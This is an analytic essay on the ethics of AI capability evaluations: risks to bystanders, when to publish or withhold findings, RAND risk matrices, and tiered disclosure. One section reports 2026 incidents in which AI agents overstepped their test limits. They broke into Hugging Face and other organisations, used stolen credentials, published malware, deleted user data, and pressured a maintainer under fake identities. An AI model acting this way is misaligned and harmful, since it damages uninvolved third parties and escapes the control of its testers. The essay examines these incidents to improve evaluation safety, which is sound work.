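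Bystanders also fall outside the rules in more ordinary research. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* discusses wearable sensors that record people near the participant. These people do not meet the definition of a human subject, so a review board may not consider their rights. One participant worried that location tracking might create legal risks for undocumented people who travelled with him.

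*Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* describes two studies of medical practices and hospitals. Legally, the studies had no human subjects, but receptionists and other employees who answered the researchers' questions could have lost their jobs over what they revealed. Their position closely resembles that of the TaskRabbit worker who received deceptive messages during the tests of GPT-4.

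According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, some writers question whether review boards should address third-party risks, since the regulations do not mention them. Others reply that researchers have a duty to avoid causing harm, whoever suffers it. The second position is more convincing for risks that researchers can identify and prevent. Because the regulations omit third parties, a board need not protect them, but that does not make it morally acceptable for researchers to endanger them.

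Getting consent from every bystander is harder. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports proposals to seek consent from individuals at risk or from the local community. It also describes how keeping participants in strict isolation while they are contagious can make this consent unnecessary, by reducing the risk to outsiders almost to zero. The participants, who have agreed to take part, then bear the burden.

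Nobody could ask the whole world to consent to publishing a finding that might help cause a pandemic, and if everyone had a veto, no such finding would be published. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, treats the distribution of risk as an ethical question in its own right and discusses the role of democratic governance in overseeing biosafety. A vote or a public authority's decision is weaker than individual consent because it can impose a risk on someone who objects, but it at least gives those exposed some influence over the person who decides.

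### Three moral tests applied to one finding

An evaluator who lacks outsiders' consent needs another way to judge whether a risk to them is acceptable. Suppose he discovers that a public chatbot lets unskilled criminals break into an outdated hospital records system. The system runs at 1,000 hospitals with technical staff and 100 small clinics without any. If he says nothing, each hospital and clinic has a 5% chance of a serious attack over the next year.

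If he publishes now, the hospitals will repair their systems, and their risk will fall to 1%. The clinics can't repair theirs without help, and the publicity will raise their risk to 20%. He could instead spend nine months helping the clinics and then publish, so that everyone repairs their systems at the same time. With nine months at the old rate and three at the 1% rate, everyone's risk for the year would be 4%.

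| Choice | Risk to each hospital | Risk to each clinic | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 5% | 5% | 55 |
| Publish now | 1% | 20% | 30 |
| Help the clinics, then publish | 4% | 4% | 44 |

**Greatest expected benefit overall.** By this test, the evaluator should publish now if all attacks are equally harmful, because publishing now leads to 14 fewer attacks than waiting. The argument for the test is that a patient at a large hospital matters as much as a patient at a clinic. The argument against it is that it gives no weight to how the attacks are distributed. The clinics would suffer two thirds of them, although they make up only 9% of the institutions and were already the least able to cope.

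The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, which everyone has unless something overrides it. He thinks an exposure can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. On this finding alone, publishing now fails that test because it quadruples the clinics' risk and gives them nothing in return. Waiting passes because it lowers everyone's risk from 5% to 4%.

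Looking at the whole system could change the answer. A clinic that loses from one quick publication might still gain from a general practice of quick publication, if most reports concern software that updates itself. But the clinics themselves have to gain, not just hospitals on average, and a clinic that always gets repairs last may lose repeatedly.

**Justifiability to the person worst placed.** This test resembles the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. One way to apply it is to compare the strongest objections individuals could make. A clinic could object that publishing now raises its risk by 16 percentage points compared with waiting. A hospital could object that waiting raises its risk, but only by 3 points. Waiting is therefore easier to justify to whoever has the strongest objection.

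The weakness of this method is that it does not account for how many parties are affected. With 100,000 hospitals and a single clinic, it would still lead to waiting, which would result in 3,000 extra attacks on hospitals. Few people would accept that many attacks to spare one clinic its 16 points.

It is also unclear how to treat small risks to many people. If a finding gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, nobody has much to complain about beforehand, yet we should expect about one death. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to judge each person's complaint by the risk they faced beforehand or by the harm they end up suffering. Evaluators of biological capabilities face this problem in an extreme form, because a possible pandemic puts almost everyone at a small risk.

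Under all three tests, helping the clinics and then publishing is better than silence in this example, because it leaves everyone safer. The tests differ only on whether to wait, and money could remove most of that difference. If extra staff could repair the clinics' systems in one month instead of nine, everybody's risk would be about 1.3%, with about 15 expected attacks. Helping the clinics first would then be the best choice under all three tests. So an evaluator should find out whether someone can pay to protect the people with the weakest defences before trying to decide which moral theory is correct.

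### Looking for a safer way to get the same benefit

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) read the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of experiments on people, as allowing an experiment that puts human life at risk only if its humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk and cannot be obtained more safely. They argue that even a moderate programme of creating new potential pandemic viruses would pose substantial risks to human life.

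The Nuremberg judges were concerned with people whom doctors had experimented on, so Lipsitch and Galvani are extending the code to people outside the laboratory. This seems reasonable, since an accidental pandemic would kill people who were never near the experiment. Their condition about safer means is also stricter than weighing risks against benefits. An experiment whose benefits are ten times its risks still fails the condition if another experiment would yield the same benefits with less danger.

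An evaluator can often meet this condition. To learn whether a model can break into a hospital records system, the evaluator can use a copy of the system that contains only invented patient records. Hong and colleagues had their novices work with a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises U.S. funding rules for overlooking that different experiments can promote the same values. On this view, a safer project can replace a riskier one without answering the same scientific question. If an evaluator wants to run another attack test to protect clinics, he should also compare it with spending the money on repairing their software. Taken too far, this argument would rule out almost any test, because there is nearly always another good use for the money, but somebody has to find out which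 repairs the clinics need.

### When somebody else does the harm

If criminals attack a clinic after reading an evaluator's report, they are to blame for the attack, and the evaluator may conclude that he is not. Law and ordinary morality both give this reasoning some weight, since another person's free and deliberate act can weaken the connection between what someone did and a later harm. There is good reason for this, because if people had to answer for every misuse of a true statement, nobody could safely write a chemistry textbook, and criminals could silence anyone by threatening to misuse what he said.

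An evaluator can share responsibility for harm that criminals carry out using his finding. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells poison to a customer who has just said he plans to kill someone shares responsibility for the death. The evaluator's responsibility depends on how foreseeable the misuse was, how much his finding contributed, and whether the dangerous details had a good use. Publishing a general warning is much easier to justify than publishing a working method that defenders did not need.

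The misuser's guilt seems to matter more for how much we should blame the evaluator afterwards than for whether the evaluator should publish. The clinic's patients face the same danger whoever is to blame, and they would not find a 20% risk of attack more acceptable just because a criminal would carry it out.

Publishing findings about a dangerous AI capability and keeping quiet about them differ less than they seem to. Some people favour silence because publishing is an act, while keeping quiet only allows harm to happen. But published findings also do harm only when someone else chooses to misuse them, and criminals are equally to blame for attacks that a warning would have prevented. The third parties at risk also include people harmed because nobody warned them.

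People harmed because an evaluator kept quiet are easy to overlook. A hospital attacked just after a report appears can identify the report as a possible cause, but one attacked because of an evaluator's silence will probably never learn that the evaluator knew about the danger. The duty to warn is particularly strong for a developer whose own product created the danger, and for a public body whose job is to look for such dangers.

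### Tests that affected outsiders in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents harmed people outside the tests while being tested, without any misuser being involved. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

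Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test, and when it published its account of the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked because the models' safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

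*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents did. By 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither. Compensation would have given Hugging Face some share of the benefit from a test that had harmed it, though compensation after the fact is not consent. In a statement reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said it had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

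OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, without their consent, during exercises built by an outside partner. One organisation was involved only because it shared a name with a fictional target. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The model also used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

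Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. If OpenAI had kept its own incident secret, these organisations might never have learned that their systems were so easy to enter, and a criminal could have got in next.

In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and said it had notified everyone affected. It also reported that the model that attacked the company whose name had made it a target had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This exposed the company's users, who had even less connection with the test than the company did. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

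*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers should run cyber exercises without internet access by default, tell the model which targets are allowed, check that the task has a solution, and have a monitor that can end a run. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

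The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the live internet, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, to measure what a capable attacker could do (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

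The developers had agreed to AISI's tests, but the maintainer and the other people the agents targeted had not. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it accepted a risk on behalf of strangers and then relied on one of them to notice the attack. Afterwards, it contacted affected people and worked with GitHub, where the agents had been active, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and will require its testers to justify internet access each time.

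Nobody could have asked these outsiders for consent in advance, because nobody knew whom the agents would target. Isolation is the practical substitute for consent, as it is in infection studies. A test on a sealed network may miss something that a model could do on the real internet, but that burden falls mainly on the people who run the test and the public that benefits from it. This is fairer than placing the burden on whichever company or maintainer an agent happens to find.

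Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was the most severe incident it had identified. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

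The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations very differently, but that sum would do little to make a company of OpenAI's size more careful with other people's systems. An order to change its testing or give up profits could do much more.

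## Combining the criteria in one assessment

A finding may be hard to get elsewhere, which is a reason to keep quiet about it, and badly needed by defenders, which is a reason to publish it. To compare the two, an evaluator can estimate how much harm publication would add and how much it would prevent:

Added harm = attempts per year × added chance of success × harm per success × years until misusers would have known anyway.

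Benefit = existing yearly harm × share prevented × years until defenders would have known anyway.

These are the same quantities as *h* × *M* and *b* × *D*, but each rate is now split into parts that people can estimate separately. The added chance of success is the increase due to the finding itself, not to the AI model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Misusers attempt an attack twice a year. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and killing 10,000 people, so the attack already causes 200 expected deaths a year. In most years nobody dies, but about once in 50 years 10,000 people do. Publishing a certain finding would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 20 expected deaths a year. It would also let defenders prevent 10% of the existing harm, or 20 expected deaths a year. Without publication, defenders would learn of the finding a year later.

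Publication prevents 20 expected deaths in either case. It causes about 7 if misusers would have known in four months anyway, and 60 if they would have known in three years.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does a similar calculation for AI systems themselves. Several companies test whether their models could help with biological attacks, but the tests don't show how much a model with a worrying result would raise the overall risk. The GovAI report estimates this with a simple risk model based on past cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

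### Which inputs reverse the result

In both versions of the example, harm and benefit differ by a factor of three. A threefold error in any one of the following inputs would therefore make them equal, and a larger error would reverse the result.

| Input | Value in the example | Misusers would know in 4 months: publishing does net harm if the input is | Misusers would know in 3 years: publishing does net good if the input is |
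|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success | 0.1 points | above 0.3 points | below 0.03 points |
| Existing chance of success | 1% | below 0.3% | above 3% |
| Share of harm prevented | 10% | below 3.3% | above 30% |
| Defenders' delay | 1 year | below 4 months | above 3 years |

The table omits the number of attempts and the deaths per success because they can't reverse the result. Doubling either one doubles both the harm and the benefit. So two people who accept the other numbers should agree on whether to publish, even if they disagree about how many terrorists there are or how deadly an attack would be. Those disagreements will affect how much they think the decision matters.

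This stops being true if publication itself prompts attempts. In the example, each extra attempt has a 1.1% chance of killing 10,000 people, which is 110 expected deaths. In the four-month version, publishing prevents a net total of only 13 expected deaths, so a chance of about one in eight that the report inspires a single extra attempt would cancel the gain. An evaluator worried about an attention hazard should estimate it separately, because it can easily be larger than everything else in the calculation.

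Threefold errors are also quite likely. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in their laboratory trial, they could not rule out either that AI reduced novices' success by about a quarter or that it multiplied it by 2.6. If the existing chance were 1%, multiplying it by 2.6 would add 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the figure in the example. The trial measured how much the models helped, which is easier to measure than how much a report about them would help. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, noted that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make AI uplift hard to quantify, and that these limitations make it harder to set credible baselines.

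The share prevented depends on what people do with the finding, and it may be zero. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that nothing obliges developers to act on what outside evaluators find.

An evaluator who is unsure of an input should use its average, not the value he thinks most likely. Suppose he thinks there is a 75% chance that misusers would reach the finding on their own in four months and a 25% chance that they would need three years. The average is one year, and at one year the harm of publishing equals the benefit. If he had used four months, he would have thought publishing was clearly right.

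### What the model leaves out

The formula covers only one kind of attack and one kind of benefit. A finding about biology might also lead a government to change its rules for other models, which could be worth more than any direct defence. Publication can have other drawbacks, such as the time defenders spend on a false alarm. A total also doesn't show who is harmed and who is protected.

It also compares only publishing with silence. In the four-month version, publishing saves 13 lives on balance. A private warning to defenders would save 16 if it prevented 8% of the existing harm instead of 10% and nothing leaked. The evaluator would miss this option if he stopped once publishing beat silence.

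The inputs are so uncertain that the result is unreliable when harm and benefit are close. The calculation is more useful for identifying which estimate needs more work. In the example, a week spent estimating how soon misusers would learn the technique is worth far more than a week spent estimating the death toll.

### RAND's forms and scores

Many institutions prefer a procedure to an equation. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which RAND's Meselson Center released in October 2025, covers a research project from proposal to publication.

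While the proposal is awaiting approval, the lead researcher fills in a 10-question form, which typically takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. Researchers who answer "no" can skip the other questions about hazards. Those who answer "yes" or "maybe" describe the information, who might misuse it, how severe the harm could be and how they would reduce the risk. They also list the benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard that society would lose if they dropped the project or restricted the results.

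The center's leaders then decide whether the project can go ahead. For difficult cases they can convene a board of internal and external experts, but the board only advises them.

The team fills in a second form, with 16 questions, within eight weeks of starting work, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner, because by then the researchers should have a clearer idea of what they might find. They score several likelihoods from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Other questions concern how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. Researchers may not know much about these subjects, so they can answer "I don't know".

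At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again. Reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones and look for hazards that nobody expected.

The team averages its likelihood scores, does the same for its consequence scores, which run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and uses the results to find the project's place on a five-by-five grid. Each part of the grid has a recommendation:

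- **Low risk.** Proceed without restrictions.
- **Intermediate risk.** Do the research, but publish it without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data.
- **High risk.** Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical risk.** Do not do the research.

For instance, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is an intermediate risk, so its team would publish the results without the methodology.

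Researchers at RAND tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of RAND's own projects. Repeating the forms seems particularly valuable for AI evaluations because their results are hard to predict, and the paperwork takes only an hour or two.

The grid's main weakness is that it leaves out benefits. A finding that could save thousands of lives gets the same recommendation as an equally dangerous one that would interest only a few specialists. The center's leaders are supposed to consider the benefits as well, but they decide for themselves how far a large benefit should move a project from its place on the grid, and they are judging their own organisation's work.

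The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, recommends a different order to research funders. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*, it advises them to judge a proposal's scientific value first and review the biological risks only if that value is high. This saves effort because funders don't need a precise estimate of the hazard to reject a project that would achieve nothing.

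### What a risk matrix hides

Grids like RAND's are called *risk matrices*, and their scores can hide large differences. RAND took its likelihood scale from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the rules for how US intelligence analysts express probability, but merged the two lowest ranges, 1% to 5% and 5% to 20%, into a single score of 1.

In the invented example, an attempt has a 1% chance of success without publication and a 1.1% chance with it. Both would score 1, as would a 19% chance, so the grid doesn't help detect the kind of change the evaluator needs to know about.

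RAND's researchers themselves warn that one score can cover chances of both 0.01% and 1%. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, that is the difference between 1 expected death and 100. They advise particular care with unlikely but severe events, and suggest calculating the expected harm directly or comparing the event with other unlikely disasters. But dangerous AI findings are mostly about such events, so evaluators would need this exception for many of their most important cases.

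The warning draws on Cox (2008). *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* shows mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a matrix gives the same severity score to anything from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A 19% chance of 9,000 deaths means 1,710 expected deaths, and a 21% chance of 1,500 deaths means 315. On RAND's likelihood scale, the first risk scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the matrix ranks the second higher even though the first has more than five times the expected deaths.

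Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI misuse probably fits this pattern, since frauds are common and engineered pandemics are not. He also showed that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge what counts as "severe" when the consequences are uncertain.

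Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a concise way to present data and get timely results from a workshop. That is a fair defence of using them to sort a long list of projects, most of which are harmless. Part of the problem could also be fixed easily by making each step on both scales ten times the last. Then 0.01% and 1% would be two steps apart, and adding the two scores would roughly rank risks by expected harm. The scores would still leave out the benefits and how soon others would have known anyway.

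### Agencies with competing interests

Governments face a similar choice when their own hackers discover a software flaw. They can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against their enemies. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) governs this decision for flaws that are not publicly known ("equities" are the interests at stake). It favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

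Representatives of different agencies go through a list of interests, including how widely people use the product and how likely attackers are to discover the flaw themselves. If the representatives can't agree, they vote. They don't have to convert everything to one unit, which helps when they compare the safety of hospital computers with the value of spying on a hostile state. But the list doesn't specify how much each interest counts, so two groups could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

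The voting rule can give some reviewers more influence than others. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe how Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience published a report on a pilot project only after a long review of the risks. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have outsized influence because the usual approach was to remove information until everyone was satisfied.

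If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless passage, and their errors are independent, at least one will object 41% of the time and a majority less than 1% of the time. But a majority can also outvote the only reviewer who has noticed a real danger. A sensible compromise might be to let one reviewer delay publication but require several to stop it.

Keeping a flaw secret can also fail. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House released the charter amid concern about the government's hoard of flaws, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools that were then used in large attacks. In the formula, theft shortens the time until misusers know about a flaw, while defenders still don't know about it. An evaluator deciding whether to withhold a finding should therefore include the chance that somebody steals it.

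### Proportionality in European law

A different kind of weighing applies when a regulator wants to make a developer test its model. Under European Union law, such a demand must be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, drew on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office to work out what this means for evaluations. The regulator has to consider three things:

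1. **Suitability.** The evaluation must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the danger in question, and scientifically rigorous.
2. **Necessity.** No other evaluation should be at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
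3. **Balance.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model which section of code to examine. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but passing is only weak evidence that it would. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which human experts work, but harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require the cheap test first and the others only if the model does well. Each of the three can be necessary in the legal sense, because each can provide a level of information that the others can't provide as cheaply.

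Mougan and colleagues count only the burden on the developer, or on its users if a test interrupts the service, and leave out risks to third parties. This is a serious gap, because a realistic test on the live internet can put little burden on the developer and still endanger other people, as the UK AI Security Institute discovered when its agents targeted an open-source maintainer. An evaluator could fill this gap by counting risks to third parties as a further burden. Starting with the least burdensome test would then have another advantage, because if the model fails, nobody needs to develop an elicitation technique that a misuser might later steal.

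Mougan and colleagues say that the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing evaluations until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate. But if the evaluations endanger outsiders, caution is also a reason to stop earlier.

### A limit that no benefit can override

Some findings may be too dangerous to weigh against their benefits. An evaluator could, for instance, resolve never to publish a working method for causing a pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) favours setting legal limits on AI models according to the severity of the possible harm. It wants narrow rules that let most uses of AI in biology advance rapidly but prevent the development of capabilities that could lead to a pathogen able to cause mass casualties worldwide.

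Evaluators have good reasons to set a fixed limit. Estimates are least reliable for disasters that have never happened, which are also the cases where an error does the most harm. If an evaluator is wrong about a pandemic, there may be no chance to learn from the mistake. An evaluator with something to gain from publishing can also adjust two or three inputs slightly until the formula gives the answer he wants. It is much harder for him to justify breaking a rule he announced in advance.

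The objection to a rule against adding any risk of a pandemic is that ignorance also causes deaths. Suppose publishing a finding would add a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is 10 expected deaths. Suppose it would also help vaccine makers reduce the chance of the same pandemic from other causes by one in 10,000, which would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. The rule would forbid publication and so make a pandemic more likely. The evaluator could instead forbid only findings that raise the risk on balance, but he would then have to estimate both effects, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

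A fixed limit is easiest to defend if it covers a narrow class of content and applies only to public release. Vaccine makers may need to know about a dangerous method, but they rarely need it to be public. A ban on whole subjects, or on telling anyone, would be much more likely to lead to deaths.

Outright refusals seem to be rare. The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give an extra review to papers on dual-use research of concern. According to the National Academies, the committee has asked for changes but has not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity. This may mean that editing is usually enough, that the committee is too lenient, or that scientists don't submit their most dangerous work.

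### When publication cannot be undone

Nobody can withdraw a finding once enough people have read it. An evaluator who expects to learn something that could change his mind therefore has a reason to wait, since he can still publish later.

Suppose that in the earlier example he thinks it equally likely that misusers would have the finding in four months or in three years. Publishing now would be expected to cause 33 deaths and prevent 20, a net loss of 13 lives. Never publishing would neither cause nor prevent any deaths. But he could spend a month finding out how hard the technique is to discover, and publish only if the answer is four months. This would give him an even chance of saving 13 lives on balance, an expected gain of about 7. The delay causes no net loss of life in this example, because publication would add and prevent deaths at the same rate.

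If defenders could prevent 60 deaths a year instead of 20, publishing immediately would be right on average, and each month of delay would lead to about 3 more deaths. Those deaths are as irreversible as any that publication causes. Waiting also achieves nothing if the evaluator has no plan for learning more.

Private sharing is only partly reversible, because an evaluator can show a finding to more people later but can't make the first readers forget it. One expert told RAND's researchers that once the government has a piece of information, it is very difficult to control where it goes next, even if it is meant only for people who need to know.

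A finding can easily stay secret longer than intended, because keeping it secret requires no action. The US charter on software flaws addresses this by requiring agencies to review each year any flaw they have kept secret. An AI evaluator would probably need to review its secret findings more often, because another developer could release a model with the same capability within a few months.

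## Investigating, recording and sharing are separate decisions

An evaluator can decline to run a test, run it but keep no record, or record the finding but keep it secret. Each of these refusals prevents a different harm, and some are much harder to reverse than others.

### Whether to run the test

Refusing to investigate prevents the harms that come from the test itself, such as an agent attacking a stranger's computer, and it leaves nothing for anyone to steal or leak. But everyone who needed the answer has to guess, including a developer deciding whether to release the model and a government deciding whether to restrict it. The evaluator can still run the test later, but if thousands of people have downloaded the model by then, the answer will come too late to affect its release.

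The case for refusing is strongest when the finding would help misusers and no defender could act on it. Suppose an evaluator wonders whether a model can help with a type of biological attack that nobody knows how to detect or treat. If defenders can't act on the answer, getting it early doesn't help them. If the answer has a 2% chance of leaking and a leak would do 500 units of harm, running the test has an expected harm of 10 units and no benefit.

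The usual reply is that the capability exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and misusers with access to the model can ask it the same questions. The claim that nobody could act is also open to doubt, because even if doctors are helpless, the developer might be able to filter the model's answers or keep it off the market. So the case for refusing to test requires that the result would change nobody's decisions, including the developer's and the government's. This is most plausible for an open-weight model already in wide circulation, and even then the result might affect how the developer releases the next one.

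But that reply holds only if the test measures capabilities the model already has. An evaluator who trains a model further to see how dangerous it can become creates a new capability. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but could still defend the test on the grounds that anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could train it in the same way. That defence doesn't apply to a closed model that customers can use but not retrain. A dangerous version would exist only because the evaluator had made it, and misusers could get it only by stealing it from the evaluator or the developer. Unless theft of the original model is a serious possibility, the evaluator will learn more about the actual risk by testing what customers can do.

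The reply is also weaker for a capability that misusers would be unlikely to look for. A large model can probably do many harmful things that nobody has thought to ask for. Misusers might take years to try one of them, but they could try it sooner if an evaluator finds it first and the result gets out.

Some tests produce the harmful thing itself. If an evaluator asks a model to design a dangerous molecule and it succeeds, he learns that the model can do it, but he also now has the design. He can often avoid this by asking for a harmless molecule that is about as hard to design.

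An evaluator can also investigate less. If a developer has promised to restrict any model that scores above 50% on some test, and a new model scores 70% on the first attempt, the developer already has to restrict it. Several more weeks of elicitation might raise the score to 90%, but they would also produce a technique worth stealing. The extra work is useful only if the developer still has to decide how strong the restrictions should be.

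### Whether to keep a record

A record can be stolen, leaked or demanded by a court. An evaluator who never makes one avoids these risks, but then nobody can check the result, compare it with the next model's, or correct it if it is wrong. The mistaken alarm over the botulinum toxin lasted for years because few laboratories could examine the evidence, and it might have lasted longer if the original researchers had kept none.

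Even when a finding is too dangerous to publish, the danger is rarely a good reason not to record it, because far fewer people will read a private record. Suppose a finding would do 100 units of harm if it were published or stolen, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing the evaluator's record. Keeping the record for five years then does about 5 units of expected harm. It is worth keeping if it does more good than that, for instance by helping the team recognise the same weakness in a later model.

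If an evaluator isn't sure how dangerous a finding is, he has a reason to record it now and put off publishing it. He can still publish it a month later, but if he hasn't written it down, he may be unable to reconstruct it by then, because the developer has withdrawn the model or the person who ran the test has left.

The most common exception is probably insecure storage. A small research group may keep its files in a shared online folder that dozens of former members can still open. It should restrict access first, or ask a better-protected organisation to hold the file. If it can do neither, a one-page description of the result may be all it can safely keep.

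The law may also force an evaluator to hand over a record. Public universities and government laboratories may be particularly exposed, because outsiders can often request their files under freedom-of-information laws. If a record would help misusers, this is a reason to keep it from them. But the prospect of embarrassment in court is a bad reason for a developer to avoid writing something down, since harmed third parties may need that evidence.

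Sometimes the record is itself dangerous. A thief could use a model trained to be harmful, or a working exploit, without further explanation. The evaluator can destroy the model or exploit and keep a description of what he made and how it performed. Others will then be unable to repeat his measurements, so he might first let a trusted colleague repeat them. RAND's forms can similarly preserve a research team's judgements about a hazard without containing the hazard.

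### Whom to tell

Refusing to share a finding stops misusers from learning of it through publication, but it also stops defenders who don't already know of it from acting on it. The evaluator can decide to share the finding at any time, but he can't undo whatever happened during the delay.

He can usually give different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding, rather than telling everyone or nobody. This is called *tiered disclosure*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, sets out such a scheme in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which covers tests of whether AI systems could help with biological attacks. The forum drew up the tiers after discussions with experts.

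| Tier | Who sees it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question and general method, who took part, which models the evaluators tested, example tasks, headline results and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and how the evaluators enhanced the model |
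| Private | Those who need it for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data and private datasets |

The scheme is deliberately cautious, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The forum has listed 18 kinds of information, and the right tier for 8 of them may depend on the results. For instance, an evaluator would normally publish a headline finding but should withhold it if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

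Information about a specific weakness can reach a wider audience after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The time limit prevents a developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. But it suits models that run on the developer's own computers better than open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. A method of exploiting those copies could be just as dangerous after 12 months as on the first day.

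The Frontier Model Forum is less clear about whether to name the model. In one place, it recommends naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger. In another, it recommends not publishing which model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A public model with a serious weakness falls under both recommendations. Naming the model seems better if outsiders could do something about the weakness, and withholding the name seems better if only the developer could.

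#### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about how openly evaluators should describe their elicitation methods, which the forum calls model enhancements. Many wanted evaluators to publish them, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't try very hard. But the same methods could help people misuse models. Because too few experts agreed on making this information public, the forum assigned it to trusted networks.

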